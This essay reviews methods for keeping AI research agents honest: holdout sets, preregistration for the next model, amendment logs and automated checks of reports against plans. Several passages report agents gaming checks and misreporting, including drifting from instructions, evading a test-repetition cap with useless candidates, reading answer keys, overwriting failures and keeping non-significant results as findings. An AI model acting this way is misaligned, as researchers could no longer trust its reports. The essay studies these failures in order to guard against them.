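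Small holdouts become unreliable fastest with repeated use. Xu and Chen cite work by Hu and Tang (2026) on systems that repeatedly modify themselves and keep whatever improves their score. When these systems used 16 items to choose changes, the final score overstated accuracy on unseen data by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items, the gap was far smaller.

A holdout also can't reveal a fault that affects all the data equally. Xu and Chen began with a search that seemed to improve a small language model for ageing research, and the gain held up on a second set of questions. An audit then found that the software had been sending the model the correct answer with each question. The second set had gone through the same software, so it had the same fault.

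### An agent loop with a final test

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) shows what a holdout can add to an ordinary search. The set-up has four files: written instructions, a scoring program that the agent may not change, one script that it may change, and a log of every attempt. The agent edits the script, runs the scoring program, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats this about 200 times. The researcher scores the holdout once, after the search ends.

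The task was to combine 23 forecasters' predictions of economic growth in the euro area. A simple average of the forecasts is known to be hard to beat. Shin ran three separate searches on data up to 2016, and assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had finished. The errors below are relative to the simple average's error, so a figure under 1 is an improvement.

| | Attempts | Error in the search data | Error in the later data |
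|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| Run 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| Run 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

All three runs looked successful during the search. On the later data, the gains in the first two shrank by more than half, and the third did worse than the simple average. Run 3 had looked better than Run 1 in the search, so choosing between them by search score alone would have favored the wrong one. Even the two successes are uncertain, because the later data cover only 36 quarters, and one-sided tests against the simple average gave p-values of 0.18 and 0.13.

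The log also shows that the agent drifted from its instructions. It was told to tune one particular method and not to combine it with others, but was also encouraged to try more radical ideas if progress stalled. All three runs eventually moved beyond simple tuning. Run 3 stayed closest to the original method and did worst on the later data, so drift from the instructions wasn't what made a result fail. Readers still need to know about the drift, because the final script may answer a different question from the one the researcher asked.

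The agent had no file with the later data, but the language model behind it may have learned about growth in those years during training. Shin therefore describes the holdout as a guardrail rather than proof. The pattern is the same without 2020, the year a model would be most likely to have memorized.

### Testing on the next model

Future data would remove the doubt about the model's memory, but economists may have to wait years for enough of it. For experiments that use a language model as the measuring instrument, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest waiting for a new model instead. The researcher develops the prompts and settings on current models, then registers them along with a rule for which future models are eligible. The researcher then runs the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released after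 registration. They can't have tuned the prompts to that model unless they had early access to it.

The rule for which new models are eligible has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. Otherwise a researcher who disliked the result could declare the new model unsuitable and wait for another. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families and setting limits on price, benchmark scores and the share of unusable answers.

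They tested the idea on two tasks where the right answer was known. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the true share is presumably zero. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time. Thomas and colleagues tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on models from four companies. They counted a "hack" when at least 3% of reviews came out as AI-written, or when the model picked the second day in at least 53% of pairs. They then checked whether the same combination also worked on the next model:

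| | Hacks on one model | Did not carry over to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| Preregistered test, both tasks | 7 | 6 (86%) |

The first two rows pool all the releases in the study. The preregistered test used Grok 4.20, which came out six days after the method was registered on 25 March 2026. The test's seven cases are also in the totals above.

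If a more cunning researcher had registered the combination with the strongest result so far, or the one that had worked most often, at least 60% of hacks would still have failed to carry over. Within a single company's models, the figure was at least 50%, though from few cases. Using a newer model without committing in advance would not have helped, since four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 combinations.

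### How much of the failure to carry over is noise?

Chance alone would produce a result similar to the food-diary one. Suppose a model picks between the two days at random. In 100 pairs, it would pick the second day 50 times on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the chance of 53 or more is about 31%. A "hack" that was only a lucky score would therefore fail to recur 69% of the time, close to the 73% that Thomas and colleagues found. The preregistered test doesn't rule out chance either. Five of its six food-diary hacks did not carry over, and luck alone would produce at least five failures about 40% of the time.

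This simple model isn't exact, because the language models do not answer at random and all of them saw the same 100 pairs. But the published scores can be compared without it. For the food diaries, 44 of the 184 combinations of model and settings with usable results (24%) reached the 53% threshold. Among combinations that had just hacked the previous model, 12 of 44 (27%) did. A successful hack on one model was therefore of almost no use in predicting success on the next, as one would expect if most of these hacks were small accidents.

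Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%. They chose the lower threshold to make a shift of about three points detectable, and report that the protection also holds at most other thresholds. But only two of the 184 results reached 59%. Both came from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which gave fewer than 100 usable answers, so its proper threshold would be even higher. The food-diary task therefore contains very few hacks that would have passed a normal significance test, and provides little evidence about whether the next model would stop them.

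The peer-review task is better evidence because any "AI-written" label there is a mistake by the model, not a fluctuation around 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none or almost none of the reviews as AI-written when it read them one at a time, but 11% to 13% when it read them in batches of ten. The next models with usable results labelled none of the reviews as AI-written in those settings. New reviews would probably have produced the same error in Sonnet 4.6, so changing the model can reveal an error specific to one model that new data would miss.

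If noise explains most failures to carry over, the method still protects against false findings, because a lucky result rarely holds up in a second test. But a researcher could then get much of the same protection immediately by testing the current model on new items. Thomas and colleagues compared the next model with the same model on resampled data only for real effects, and both tests detected about equally many. They did not rerun each hack on the same model with 100 new food diaries. If 70% of the hacks disappeared in that test too, waiting for the next model would add little on this kind of task.

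The wait is fairly short. For someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, the median time to the next eligible model was 10.3 days and the mean was 14.5. That is long for an agent that finishes its experiment in an afternoon, but one release can be used to test every pending plan. Those tests would need a shared error budget.

The method doesn't stop a researcher from registering many plans and reporting only one. If each hack has a 27% chance of carrying over, the chance that at least one of ten independent hacks does is 96%. Thomas and colleagues point to safeguards at existing registries, such as the block on near-duplicates and OSF's requirement that private plans eventually become public. They also call for a public registry of all preregistered analyses that use language models.

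Another weakness is that some people can use a model before its release. Grok 4.20 came out six days after the registration, so it almost certainly existed inside xAI, its developer, when Thomas and colleagues wrote their plan. This doesn't matter for university researchers who couldn't use it, but an employee of an AI company, or an agent running there, may be able to try the next model weeks before the public can, and would have to register before that access begins.

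The method also works only for research in which a language model labels texts, grades answers or stands in for people, and only when the claim is meant to hold for more than one model. If the agent has already searched an old economic dataset, a new model doesn't make that data unseen again. For the comparison of training methods described earlier, the team would still need 906 items per arm that the agent has never seen, held by someone who won't release them until the plan is locked.

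## Amending the plan and recording deviations

Locking a plan stops people from quietly editing it, but the plan may still be wrong. After an experiment starts, a server may crash, a company may retire a model, or the scoring code may misread correct answers, and following the original plan exactly would then give a worse result. If the team foresaw the problem and wrote a branch for it in advance, it can follow that branch. Otherwise, it has to change the plan and record what changed, why, and what it already knew about the results.

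### Amendments and deviations under GLP

GLP treats a decision to change the plan differently from a failure to follow it. The OECD Principles call an intended change after the study has begun an amendment, and an unintended departure a deviation. If a laboratory decides to weigh its rats twice a week instead of once, it needs an amendment. If a technician forgets to weigh them one Tuesday, that is a deviation. FDA's comparison of the texts gives these rules:

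| | US rules (FDA and EPA) | OECD text |
|---|---|---|
| **Who signs an amendment** | The study director, with a date | The study director, with a date |
| **What reason it needs** | The laboratory documents the reasons | The laboratory justifies the change |
| **Where the amendment goes** | With the protocol | With the study plan |
| **How a deviation goes on record** | No separate rule in the section on protocols | The study director, or the investigator in charge of that phase, promptly describes, explains, acknowledges and dates it |
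| **Where the deviation record goes** | Not specified | With the raw data |

The two texts agree almost completely on amendments. Neither requires the sponsor to sign an amendment, even though the US rules require the sponsor to approve the original protocol. The requirement to document changes is broad. When FDA revised its regulations in 1987, it explained that even replacing the study director counts as a protocol change that the laboratory must document and explain.

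Under the US rules, the quality assurance unit must determine that every deviation from the protocol was properly authorised and documented, according to FindLaw's copy of the FDA rule. The EPA's version, in the eCFR, is nearly identical. The unit also checks the final report and signs a statement for it, but the statement only has to give the dates of the unit's inspections and of its reports to management, not what the inspections found. The final report must set out the procedures in the protocol, including any changes to the original. Once the study director has signed the report, it too can be changed only through a formal amendment.

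Similarly, anyone who corrects a data entry must leave the original readable and add the reason, the date and their name. Under the OECD text, computer systems should also keep a full record of every change. An agent's log should work the same way, with each correction added as a new entry.

The rules permit changes because following a plan rigidly can ruin a study. If a supplier delivers contaminated feed, a laboratory will learn more by switching suppliers than by continuing to use the feed. But if it doesn't report the switch, readers will judge a different experiment from the one it ran. Staff at IBT made this kind of unreported change when they replaced dead rats.

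Under GLP, the study director has to give a reason for each amendment but doesn't have to state which results anyone had seen by then. The amendment form for agents should require both the reason and the results seen, because an agent can compute its main result in seconds and think of a respectable reason for almost any change.

### When nobody checks for changes

Outside regulated laboratories, many changes go unreported. Claesen and colleagues found deviations in 25 of 27 preregistered psychology studies. The original researchers disclosed every deviation in one of the 25, some in 15 and none in nine. Most of the deviations concerned the sample size, the exclusions or the statistical analysis. All the articles carried a preregistration badge, so readers had good reason to assume that the researchers had followed their plans. The studies came from one journal between 2015 and 2017, when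 preregistration was new, and later researchers may do better.

George Ofosu and Daniel Posner examined 195 pre-analysis plans in economics and political science from two registries. BITSS's *Pre-Analysis Plans*, a summary of their project, reports that they compared 93 of the plans with publicly available papers and found that plans varied significantly in how well they achieved their goals. The other 102 plans had no paper to compare. Some of those projects may have been unfinished, but a plan can't limit how researchers report their results if they never release a paper.

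In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), Daniël Lakens argues that a deviation can make a test more or less severe, meaning more or less likely to expose a false claim, and can also make the conclusion more valid. Suppose an agent finds that 20 test items have wrong answer keys. If it drops them before anyone has seen the scores, the measurement improves and nobody can use the choice to steer the result. If the agent looks for faulty items only after the new method has lost the comparison, it will probably find more faults among the items that method failed. Dropping those items may still improve the measurement, but it makes the test less severe.

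### What researchers knew when they amended

Several AI papers from 2026 log their amendments in enough detail to show which came before the affected results.

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) studied how language models revise their probability estimates. In a first trial run, the program often failed to read the models' answers, so Jhang changed the reading rule after looking at the types of failure but not at the probabilities. The amendment clearly improved the test, because the new rule read 100% and 98.9% of the first answers from two of the models in the main study, while the old one would have read 77% and 58%.

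After the main run had begun, Jhang changed one more rule so that a call that never reached the server would no longer invalidate a whole session. Jhang's software covers the plan, prompts and code with a single hash, so even this small change required a complete rerun for the affected model. The formal analysis began only after every planned call had a recorded outcome, which reduces the risk of discarding a finished run to get a better result. Jhang was less strict with some models added later, and ran the analysis program once on three of them as a technical test whose output included early estimates. Jhang discloses this and reports that the only later change corrected a counting error.

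A failed test can also lead to a legitimate amendment. Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, tried to make a small model use information that it encoded but ignored. A detector was supposed to switch on a correction when the model needed it, but never did so in 2,400 cases. Xun therefore amended the plan, removing the detector and setting the criteria for a second experiment before collecting its data. That experiment failed too, so under the amendment's terms the planned follow-up did not go ahead, and both failures stay on record.

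An amendment can be written before the data it governs and still protect the researcher's preferred hypothesis. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* lists 14 amendments with the evidence available at each, and the tenth is an example. It concerned a comparison between asking a model for citations and asking it for a long answer. The plan had rules for a clearly positive difference in invented citations and for a difference near zero, but none for a negative difference. Then an exploratory run on a different model came out negative. Under the first draft of the amendment, every possible outcome would have been compatible with the paper's hypothesis. That draft was rejected in two rounds of review, and the final version counted a difference of −5 points or lower as evidence against the claim that the request for citations was responsible for the invented ones. The main experiment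 gave +28 points, so the new rule did not apply.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports 63 amendments to three plans for testing whether models act against their own moral judgment. Ten came after relevant data or a verdict, and the paper labels them as such. Some of the other 53 came after data collection but before the analysis they governed. These offer weaker protection than amendments made before data collection, because earlier results from the same data may suggest which new analysis will succeed.

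One of the ten late amendments replaced a pass mark. A check on the measuring method required agreement of at least 0.80, and the two attempts scored 0.688 and 0.766. Reblitz-Richardson then calculated that even a perfect method would score only about 0.74, because the model's answers vary randomly, and set a new pass mark at 90% of that, or 0.668. The original mark was too high, but Reblitz-Richardson chose the 90% after seeing the scores, and at 93% the first attempt would have failed. The paper properly reports both the original failure and the later pass.

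### A running record of hypotheses

Amendments suit a plan that changes a few times, but during exploration an agent may revise its hypothesis after almost every test. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) proposes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol to track these revisions.

The agent enters each hypothesis in a registry, along with an observation that would test it and the probability that it is true. Whenever the agent attaches evidence, it states a new probability and explains the change. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only at 0.8 or above, and as refuted only at 0.2 or below. It can also refine a hypothesis, merge several into one, or shelve one that it can't test further. The registry never deletes an entry, and each entry contains a hash of the one before.

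Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the system on questions about which crystal structures a computer model of atomic forces would favor. In one run the agent proposed 16 hypotheses, resolved or shelved all of them, and merged several into a final rule with a probability of 0.97. In another task it assigned a probability of 0.50 to an explanation based on electron states, lowered that to 0.14, and tried a refined version that ended at 0.18. A paper that reported only the final rule would normally leave out both failures.

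This is a good record of a search, but it commits the agent to very little. The agent chooses each test after seeing the last result, decides when to stop, and certifies most of its own evidence as trustworthy. It also makes up the probabilities instead of calculating them with a formula, so the 0.8 threshold doesn't limit the rate of false findings. Merged hypotheses entered the registry with an average probability of 0.81, already above the threshold for support. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the agent may have judged these hypotheses well or may not have tested them hard enough, and suggest adding an independent auditor.

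Mullick and Tüzün (2026) come closer to a commitment in *Knowing the Store*. They recorded 106 predictions about AI memory systems, each before the run that tested it, and report that 34 were wrong. But they chose some of the later tests after seeing earlier results.

### Five changes to one experiment

Suppose an agent is running the confirmatory test described earlier, which compares a new training method with the baseline on 906 items each. No published rule covers every possible change to the plan, but the principles above suggest handling changes as follows. "The approver" is the person who signed the plan.

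| Change | Were results visible? | Who must approve? | Does the test stay confirmatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repeat a crashed run** | No, if it crashed before scoring | Nobody in advance, if the plan has a restart rule; the approver acknowledges the crash afterwards | Yes, with the same settings, seed and items |
| **Fix a parsing bug** | The answers may be, but not the scores | The approver, before anyone sees the scores | Yes, if the fix applies to both arms |
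| **Replace a withdrawn model** | Perhaps, for items already scored | The approver, who also names the replacement | Yes, but only for the replacement, and only if nobody used the scores to choose it |
| **Replace the outcome measure** | Usually | The approver, who should have no stake in the result | Only if nobody has seen any scores |
| **Add samples after a near miss** | Yes, by definition | The approver, as a new experiment | No, but the new samples alone can form a new test |

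Repeating a crashed run is harmless only if the crash was unrelated to the answers. Difficult items tend to produce long answers, which sometimes exhaust a computer's memory. If the agent restarts the run and skips the items that caused the crash, the failure rate will fall because difficult items have been left out.

A correct fix to a parsing bug can change an experiment's verdict. Suppose the baseline fails 181 items and the new method fails 155, which gives a p-value of 0.12. The agent then finds that the program parsed ten of the new method's correct answers incorrectly. Correcting only those lowers the new method's count to 145 and the p-value to 0.03, so the test passes. But if the program also parsed ten of the baseline's correct answers incorrectly, fixing both arms gives 171 failures against 145 and a p-value of 0.11. An agent that looks for bugs only in results it dislikes can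 therefore produce a spurious improvement even if every correction is valid.

When a company withdraws a model halfway through an experiment, the agent usually can't control the timing, but it does choose the replacement. If it tries three replacements and keeps the best, it has started a new search. It also shouldn't combine results from the old and new models, since the two arms might then contain different proportions of results from each. Both arms should start again on the replacement, and the report should mention the unfinished test.

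Replacing the outcome measure is the most serious change, because it changes the question the experiment answers. If the failure rate shows no improvement and the agent proposes user ratings instead, the ratings may be worth reporting, but as an exploratory result alongside the failure rate. This is true even if the approver agrees that user ratings are a better measure, because the agent proposed them after seeing the failure rate.

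The number of deviations is a poor measure of how much they matter. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of whether coding agents obey a file of rules, lists 19 departures from its registration. Only three limited what the data could show, but because of one of them, the data could not show whether the file changes an agent's behavior at the boundaries the study tested.

### Adding samples after a near miss

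Suppose the test above ends with a p-value of 0.08. The agent proposes adding another 906 items per arm and testing all 1,812 per arm together at the 5% level. More data usually gives a better answer, but this plan gives the agent a second chance at a false positive, because it would not have asked for more data if the first p-value had been 0.04.

Call the z-statistic from the original items Z₁ and the one from the added items Z₂. If there is no real effect, the false-positive rate of this procedure is

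0.05 + P(1.645 < |Z₁| < 1.96 and |Z₁ + Z₂| / √2 > 1.96)

An agent that doubles its sample whenever the p-value falls between 0.05 and 0.10 raises its false-positive rate from 5% to about 5.8%. When there is no real effect, 5% of experiments fall in that range, and about 16% of those become significant after doubling, which adds 0.8 percentage points.

That is a small increase for one extension under a fixed rule. Usually there is no rule, however, and an agent that asks once can ask again. If it tests after every equal batch of data and stops at the first significant result, the risk grows quickly:

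| Maximum number of tests | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

If the agent never has to stop, it will eventually find a significant result with near certainty. Statisticians call this problem optional stopping.

A safer response to the near miss is to report that the original test did not show an improvement, then write a new plan for 906 fresh items per arm and analyse those alone. The new test has the usual 5% false-positive rate. If the team would accept a success in either test, and runs the second only after a near miss, the combined false-positive rate is 5% + (5% × 5%), or 5.25%. This approach loses some statistical power because the second test ignores the first set of items.

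In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, this choice was harder. The main interaction test had already found no significant effect when the researcher noticed that only 12 of the 23 registered models had run, which cut the chance of detecting the expected effect from 97.5% to 73%. The thirteenth amendment added three of the missing models, set the stopping point by statistical power regardless of the new result, and committed the researcher to reporting both analyses. The second analysis, with 83% power, also found no significant effect. The amendment prevented repeated extensions, but the researcher still added data only after a null result, so a significant result in the second analysis would have deserved less confidence than one in the original test.

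A plan can leave room for optional stopping without mentioning it. *Everything but the Software* (2026) registered three possible sample sizes, 12, 21 or 33 runs per model and arm, but recorded its choice of 21 only in its code repository. The paper states that this choice came before data collection, but readers can't verify that from the registration.

### When amendments become routine

An agent can write a well-argued amendment in less time than a person needs to read it. Even without full automation, changes can come quickly. The only plan that changed in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) had an addendum 15 minutes after it was created, according to the researchers' own file dates. Reblitz-Richardson's third plan had 29 amendments in six days. The plan for *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) went through versions 1.1 to 1.10, and only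 the original and the first two revisions were written before any model was called. One revision restored a model that an earlier revision had dropped, and the next revision removed it again before anyone had used it.

These logs are much better than no record, but an approver who receives five amendments a day will soon start to skim them, and the numbering makes every change look equally important. In *Externalise the Memory* (2026), for example, the fifteenth amendment added new experimental conditions after the main results, and the sixteenth, on the same day, corrected the units on one measurement.

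Small changes can also add up. In the running example, if the baseline fails 181 items, the new method may fail at most 148. Suppose the agent asks ten times to allow one more failure, each time with a plausible argument about a doubtful item. The limit rises to 158, and a result with a p-value of 0.17 now passes. An approver who compares each version only with the previous one will see ten trivial edits. The software should therefore always show the original plan next to the proposed one.

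Sorting the amendments would reduce the reviewer's load. Only three of the 14 in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* affected how to interpret a registered result, while many of the others dealt with matters like file codes and billing. A program could send a person any change to the data, exclusions, outcome, sample size or verdict rule, and log the rest for a weekly check. It should sort by which parts of the plan or code changed, since an agent that wants quick approval could describe a new exclusion as a technical fix. The program will sometimes misjudge a change, such as a new time limit that looks technical but could turn slow correct answers into failures.

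Another option is to make each amendment take extra work. Jhang's software required new trial runs after any change to the plan or code, which gives a researcher a reason to settle the details first. A few extra runs may not deter an agent, so a team could also cap the number of changes to the important parts of a plan. After three such changes, for example, the plan would expire, and the agent would need a new plan and fresh test data.

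A cap can have side effects. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), a study of how agents divide their measurements between new and old candidates, registered a limit on how often an agent could repeat a test. In trial runs the agents got around the limit by proposing new candidates, most of them useless, and the researchers withdrew it before the main run. An agent allowed only three amendments might similarly pack ten changes into each one, or write a plan too vague to ever need amending, and the approver would have to send back both.

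## Checking the finished report against the plan

A plan and a full log of amendments hardly constrain an agent if nobody compares them with the finished report. The comparison is slow and dull, and people rarely do it. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at trial registry information in the previous two years. It also cites a study of the PLOS journals suggesting that very few editors and reviewers engage with registrations at all. Authors may not check either, so some undisclosed changes are probably honest oversights.

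### COMPare's letters to medical journals

The Oxford-based COMPare project tested what happens when someone checks published trials against their plans. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, followed five leading medical journals that had endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard that requires authors to document and explain changes to a trial's protocol. As each new trial came out, they compared its published outcomes with the planned ones and sent the journal a correction letter if the two didn't match.

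According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, articles on 67 trials left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so, more than five of each per trial. The people who checked these trials sent letters about 58 of them, or 87%. The outcome totals mix primary and secondary outcomes, so they don't show how often a trial's main result changed. Some of the missing outcomes may have appeared in later articles.

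In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues used the replies to the project's letters to examine how well trialists understood correct reporting. Editors and trialists were typically dismissive. Some replies misrepresented ethical standards, and some attacked the critics personally. The journals had endorsed the rule, the plans were available, and the critics had pointed out the exact mismatch, but they often didn't get a constructive answer.

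### The comparison step by step

A person or a program can compare a report with its plan in five steps:

1. List every outcome in the locked plan, with its measure, sample, time point and verdict rule.
2. Find each one in the report. It counts as reported only if all these details match, and a null result has to be there too.
3. List every outcome in the report that is not in the plan.
4. Match each difference to a logged amendment, and check what results were visible when someone approved it.
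5. Restore any planned outcome that is missing, and label whatever remains unexplained as exploratory.

The third step is easy to skip, because a checker who works down the plan has no reason to notice additions. A trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in young people shows why additions matter. The protocol listed eight outcomes, and the drug did no better than a placebo on any of them. After the first analysis, the researchers added at least 19 more outcomes, four of which were positive. The drug's maker used the trial to market the drug for children and teenagers for years.

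Cummins and colleagues give an invented diabetes trial as an example. The right-hand column below applies the five steps to it, assuming that the researchers logged no amendments:

| Registered plan | Published paper | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Main outcome: change in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, by week 24 | Share of patients with HbA1c below 7.0% at week 24 | Report the planned outcome; label the new one exploratory |
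| Exclude patients with a kidney filtration rate below 30 mL/min | Excluded those below 45 mL/min | Repeat the analysis with any excluded patients who have data; otherwise limit the claim and disclose the change |
| 300 patients | 212, because recruitment was slow | Still confirmatory if the results played no part in stopping; disclose the loss of power |
| Secondary outcome: change in body weight | Not found | Look in the supplement, then ask for it |

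The smaller sample matters even if the reason for it is innocent. If 300 patients gave the trial an 80% chance of detecting the expected effect, 212 give it about 65%.

An agent's experiment can be much easier to check than a clinical trial if the plan is a structured file. In the earlier comparison of training methods, a program could confirm that each arm has 906 scored items, recount the failures from the raw outputs and apply the limit of 148 without anyone having to interpret prose.

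### Automated comparison of prose

Many plans and most reports are still written in prose. RegCheck, a free tool from the University of Bern and Oxford, uses a language model to compare them. The user first chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the primary outcome. The software splits both documents into short passages and selects the most relevant ones for each item. The model then reads those passages and returns one of three verdicts: deviation, no deviation or insufficient evidence. Each verdict comes with exact quotations, so the user can check it without rereading both documents.

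The model judges each item in a separate call by default, because an early mistake about the hypotheses could otherwise influence its judgement of the statistics. Fixed prompts also matter, because two reviewers who each paste the documents into a chatbot with differently worded prompts could get different answers. Cummins and colleagues cite a study in which a change as small as adding a colon to the required output format shifted a model's accuracy on a classification task by up to 76 percentage points.

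RegCheck had no published accuracy figure as of July 2026. Its developers say it has found deviations they had missed themselves, including small changes to numerical thresholds, but they warn that it can also flag trivial differences or overlook real ones. They plan to test whether it agrees with human checkers as often as the checkers agree with each other, since people often disagree about what counts as a deviation. They also plan to generate artificial papers with known inconsistencies, which would provide clear right answers but less realistic text. Economists examine the same problem in *The Utility of AI Tools in Auditing Adherence to Pre-Analysis Plans* (Clemens and Mahajan, 2026), a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

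*Set-up, validation, evaluation, and cost-benefit analysis of an AI-assisted assessment* tested a language model on the related task of identifying which responsible research practices a life-science paper reported. The model was right 90% of the time, compared with 86% for a single human reviewer, but its accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the practice. It made more errors when the paper did not report the practice. A model checking a report against a plan may make the same kind of error, which would be serious because one of its main tasks is to notice missing outcomes.

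People may still need to lead this work. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 288 researchers in 103 teams checked whether social science results could be reproduced. Teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant did better than teams that let it lead, but no better than teams without it. This finding may not carry over to comparing a report with a plan, because that is a different task and current models are much stronger than the ones those teams used.

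### Why the paper alone is not enough

Even a perfect reader can't find information that isn't in the report. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method failed 15.7% of 400 test items, while the baseline failed 20%. The agent might have tested only that method, or, as in the earlier example, it might have tested 40 useless methods and reported the luckiest. If it leaves out the other 39, the two reports can be identical word for word. A reader has to judge both the same way, so if there are equal numbers of each, nobody can classify more than 50% of them correctly.

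Luo and colleagues found almost exactly that level of accuracy in an auditing experiment. For each of four faults, they collected 200 projects by the two AI research systems described earlier, half with the fault and half without, and asked a language model to tell them apart. The model's overall accuracy rose from 51.4% with only the finished paper to 74.0% with the logs and code as well. The table gives the share of faulty projects that the model caught and the share of sound projects that it wrongly flagged.

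| Fault | Caught, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data leaked into training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Only favorable results reported | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

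Given the logs, the auditor caught twice as many cases of selective reporting, with almost no change in false alarms. The logs helped because they contain the runs that the paper omitted.

The test behind these figures favored the auditor in some respects. Its instructions named the fault to look for. Leaks and misused metrics were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues added them by hand, and for the leaks they changed the logs to match. A dishonest agent that could edit its own log would not leave such evidence there. But the auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small 2025 model, and a current model would probably make better use of the logs.

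Even so, 74% is too low for an auditor to work alone. Suppose an agent writes 100 reports and leaves out unfavorable runs from ten of them. At the rates in the table, an auditor with the logs would flag about seven of those ten and 24 of the 90 honest reports. Fewer than one flag in four would be correct, and someone would have to look into all 31.

The largest experiment with AI researchers so far produced a similar result. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) reports that Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues let 936 agents from 35 laboratories write and review studies for twelve weeks. The agents founded their own journal, whose AI referees read only the text. The referees found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because the authors had disclosed the limitation. They were right in 17 of 32 cases, or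 53%. A checker like this would treat an agent that logs its deviations much like one that hides them.

Running the code gave much clearer answers. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the saved data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The agent editor also read the code of three submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, and another overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer significant.

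Cost is a poor reason to skip the first look. The journal's 1,408 reviews cost $52.65 in total, or less than four cents each. People's time is scarcer, and reading raw logs takes a lot of it. *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026), from the AI research lab Transluce, notes that a coding agent can cherry-pick examples without leaving any sign in the final output, and that important choices get buried in hundreds of lines of logs. Transluce built a web interface that lays out each step of an agent's analysis so that a person can verify it.

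### Checks that run before release

Software can also block a report's release until the report passes its checks. *OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a dataset, chooses a question, runs experiments and writes a paper. Its code checks the work after the agent proposes an idea, after the experiments and during the writing. If an idea or a set of experiments fails its check, the agent receives the reason and must keep working.

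The check on the experiments requires every reported number to appear in the output of code that actually ran. If the agent reports two or more p-values, it must also report how many tests it ran and correct for all of them, including any left out of the paper. The headline finding must come from an analysis that the results support, unless the agent reports a null or inconclusive verdict.

Across 36 datasets, the first two checks rejected the agent's work 115 times, and only four runs passed both without a rejection. Selection of results accounted for 60 of the 87 rejections at the experiment stage but only about half of all rejections, although Li and colleagues write that it accounted for two thirds of the total. In 26 of the 36 runs, the agent tried to keep a non-significant analysis in the paper as a finding. Invented figures were much rarer than selective use of real ones, with only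 one rejection involving a number that didn't appear in any output.

However, the system's remedy conflicts with the purpose of a plan. It removes non-significant analyses from the paper, unless they are the headline, and keeps them only in the log. The agent's instructions list a failed primary test among the results to leave out. The system removed 67 of 332 analyses, or 20%. The statistical correction still counts them, which limits false positives, but the study will look unusually successful to someone who reads only the paper. A report that follows its plan includes every planned outcome, whatever its p-value. Li and colleagues could fix this by exempting from removal every analysis that the agent named before the experiments began.

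Matching a paper's numbers to the output, which the brain-imaging system CONFIRM also does, can let invented numbers through. An agent runs code about 32 times per project, which can produce a great many numbers. There are only 100 two-decimal values from 0.00 to 0.99, so if 60 of them appear somewhere in the output, an invented value in that range has a 60% chance of matching one by accident. A real number can also pass the check when the paper attaches it to the wrong claim.

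The society of 936 agents used a stronger method, a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the output files behind them. A checker can open the file behind a number and see whether the number measures what the report claims. When agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

A report can draw a wrong conclusion from a correct number. Of 552 null-result abstracts in the society, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect. Agents also plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which occur when a program sends a server too many requests, as a "collapse" in self-improvement. A plan could prevent the first mistake by specifying the wording for each possible verdict, such as "the test did not show an improvement". The software would then insert the right sentence, so the agent could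 not reword it.

### Faults that no comparison can find

A report can match its plan in every detail and still be misleading, because the comparison won't reveal an unfair baseline, unsuitable test items or an earlier attempt that the agent kept secret. Only someone who examined the design before the run could have caught the problems with the baseline and test items, and it takes a complete log to reveal the earlier attempt.

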